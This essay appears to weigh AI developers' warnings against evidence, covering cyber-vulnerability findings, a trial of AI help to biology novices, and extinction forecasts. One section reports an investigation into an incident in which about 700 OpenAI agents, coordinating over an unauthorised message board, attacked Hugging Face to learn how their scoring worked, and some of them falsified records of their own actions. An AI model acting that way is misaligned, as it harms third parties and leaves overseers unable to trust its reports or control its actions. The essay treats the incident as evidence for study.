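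In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes a later and larger sample of Anthropic's findings. In November, an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not even bugs, and one as completely wrong. Stenberg still thought the reports were of high quality, but "way too eager" to call a bug a vulnerability. This result is a reason to wait for the maintainers' verdict when a company announces a large number of vulnerabilities. It isn't a second test of Mythos, because the maintainers had also raised their own standards and Anthropic doesn't seem to disclose which model runs the service.

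### Accepting the measurements and disputing what they mean

In May 2026 METR put Mythos on its chart of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The chart showed about sixteen hours, and many people online reacted with alarm. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, was willing to assume that METR had made the chart carefully. His objections were to what people inferred from it:

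- The figure describes tasks that a model completes only half the time, and the results are much lower if the model has to succeed 80% of the time.
- The tasks all involve software, so the chart doesn't show that Mythos can do most of what a person can do in sixteen hours.
- On a broader index of capabilities, Mythos was not far from the existing trend.
- A trend that has doubled repeatedly may not continue. A baby that doubles its weight in four months will not keep doing so until college.

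Marcus and Epoch can both be right about the trend, because Epoch's seven-month lead is for cybersecurity and Marcus was writing about AI in general. He expected Mythos to complete less than 20%, and perhaps less than 10%, of the online jobs in the Remote Labor Index, another benchmark. Few other sceptics of the April announcement made a prediction that people could check.

His point about reliability matters a great deal to an employer who wants to replace a programmer, but less to someone worried about cyberattacks, because an attacker can often try again. If each attempt on a weak network had an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. Real defenders might notice the first failure and block the rest, so the lack of defenders in the British simulations is an important limitation.

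It is still unclear whether the fallout would be severe. Sceptics observed that GPT-5.5 had come out without a cyber catastrophe, but a few weeks without one is little evidence of what criminals will eventually do. Epoch concluded that Mythos's abilities were not just hype. It expected that if they became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

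### Whether AI helped novices in a biology laboratory

Developers also warn that AI could help people make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all highlighted the risk. The concern, in the paper's words, is that language models "may help novice actors acquire dual-use biological skills", meaning skills that people can use for good or harm.

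Much of the evidence for this had come from written tests, on which the best models outperformed experts. A sceptic could reply that laboratory work also takes practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Hong and colleagues tested this directly between June and August 2025. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the safety filters off. The others could use only the internet.

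Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant. The table compares these results with what the researchers assumed when they planned the trial and with what specialists and experienced forecasters predicted.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
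| Prediction by specialists and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The specialists and forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it didn't. The developers' fears about biology may have been exaggerated but sincere, rather than a sales technique, since people outside the companies overestimated the effect too.

However, so few participants succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks after seeing the results, they estimated that AI made completing the core sequence about 1.3 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The forecasters' predicted ratio of 2.25 is just inside that interval. The trial is therefore much better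 evidence against a very large benefit than against a modest one.

Other results suggested a modest benefit. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers monitored. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group became less convinced over the weeks that AI was useful.

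Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and developers have since released more capable models. The trial also didn't test how much AI might help a trained biologist.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design. A company that used fear of bioterrorism as advertising would gain little from paying for such a result, but a company that wanted lighter regulation might welcome it.

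### The attack on Hugging Face

The gravest warnings concern AI that escapes human control. "We face existential risk," Sam Altman said in 2023, as quoted in The Straits Times. Nobody can test that claim yet, but it rests on the narrower, testable claim that AI systems may pursue a goal by means their makers have forbidden and try to hide it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway.

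Many of the agents were working on cybersecurity test tasks that the designers had accidentally made impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. The agents also investigated how to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small.

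The agents deceived, coordinated and broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to, so general warnings that capable AI would misbehave were accurate. But the agents did this to pass a test, and METR found no plan to harm people or seize power. The incident is therefore a worrying precedent for warnings that AI would turn against humanity, but it does not confirm them.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. If the attack surprised a specialist in these dangers, the earlier warnings can't have been very precise about when or how something like it would happen.

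The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period METR could examine and could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its account notes otherwise. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". They also didn't check OpenAI's account of the incident. OpenAI didn't pay them but gave them free computing credits, and they used about $400,000 worth.

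A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The complaint has some merit, but a company would normally use its control over the terms to make itself look better. METR's findings were embarrassing for OpenAI, which makes them more credible than a reassuring report would have been under the same terms.

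The cause of the July attack is still unclear. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants outsiders to examine after such incidents, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would reliably fix it. Until someone answers those questions, audiences can't tell whether the attack came from an unusual combination of mistakes or from something common in how developers train their models. OpenAI paused some training afterwards, but even an easily corrected mistake could have justified that.

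### Warnings that nobody can check yet

The Straits Times reports two warnings with deadlines, both about employment, one from Amodei and one from Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman. Both will add to the industry's track record, although neither is about mass death. The table lists them with the September forecasts from Amodei and from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger.

| Warning | Made in | Deadline | What would count against it |
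|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet (Amodei) | September 2026 | September 2027 | The best models still can't sustain such an attack |
| AI could automate all professional tasks (Suleyman) | February 2026 | August 2027 | AI still can't do many of those tasks |
| AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs (Amodei) | January 2026 | January 2031 | Most of those jobs still exist |
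| The chance that AI kills everyone within the decade is above 10% (Hubinger) | September 2026 | The end of the period | Survival, but only very slightly |

Hubinger's estimate is the hardest to check. Suppose a listener thinks the true chance of extinction is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. If humanity survives, the listener's confidence in the higher figure should fall only from 50% to about 48%, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to judge the estimate. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain can build up a record over hundreds of days, but nobody can build up such a record for forecasts of extinction.

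Big Technology calls the risk of extinction "completely unquantifiable" and the percentages guesswork. That may be too strong, since evidence such as the Hugging Face attack can make an estimate more or less reasonable. But a developer's accurate near-term warnings don't make its extinction forecasts equally credible. Anthropic could run Mythos and observe its behavior before describing it, whereas extinction forecasts concern models that nobody has built and depend partly on what governments do before then.

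Audiences would have made mistakes by either believing or dismissing every warning. Someone who believed them all in 2019 would have expected GPT-2 to cause harm that nobody then found, and might have expected chatbots to help novices in the laboratory far more than they measurably did in 2025. Dismissing them all as marketing would have meant missing an advance in AI's ability to attack computer systems and having little reason to expect 700 agents to break into a company.

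Outsiders mostly confirmed that the models in the GPT-2, Mythos and biology cases had impressive abilities, but did not establish that the feared harm had followed. The Hugging Face attack did harm another company, and OpenAI's own agents carried it out, rather than the propagandists, criminals or terrorists in the other warnings.

These four cases can't establish a general accuracy rate for developers' warnings. Even if three of them counted as accurate and the four were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. They are not a random sample, because people remember warnings that are dramatic or fail conspicuously. A fair record would include every dated warning that developers have issued, and its compilers would decide what counts as accurate before looking at the results.
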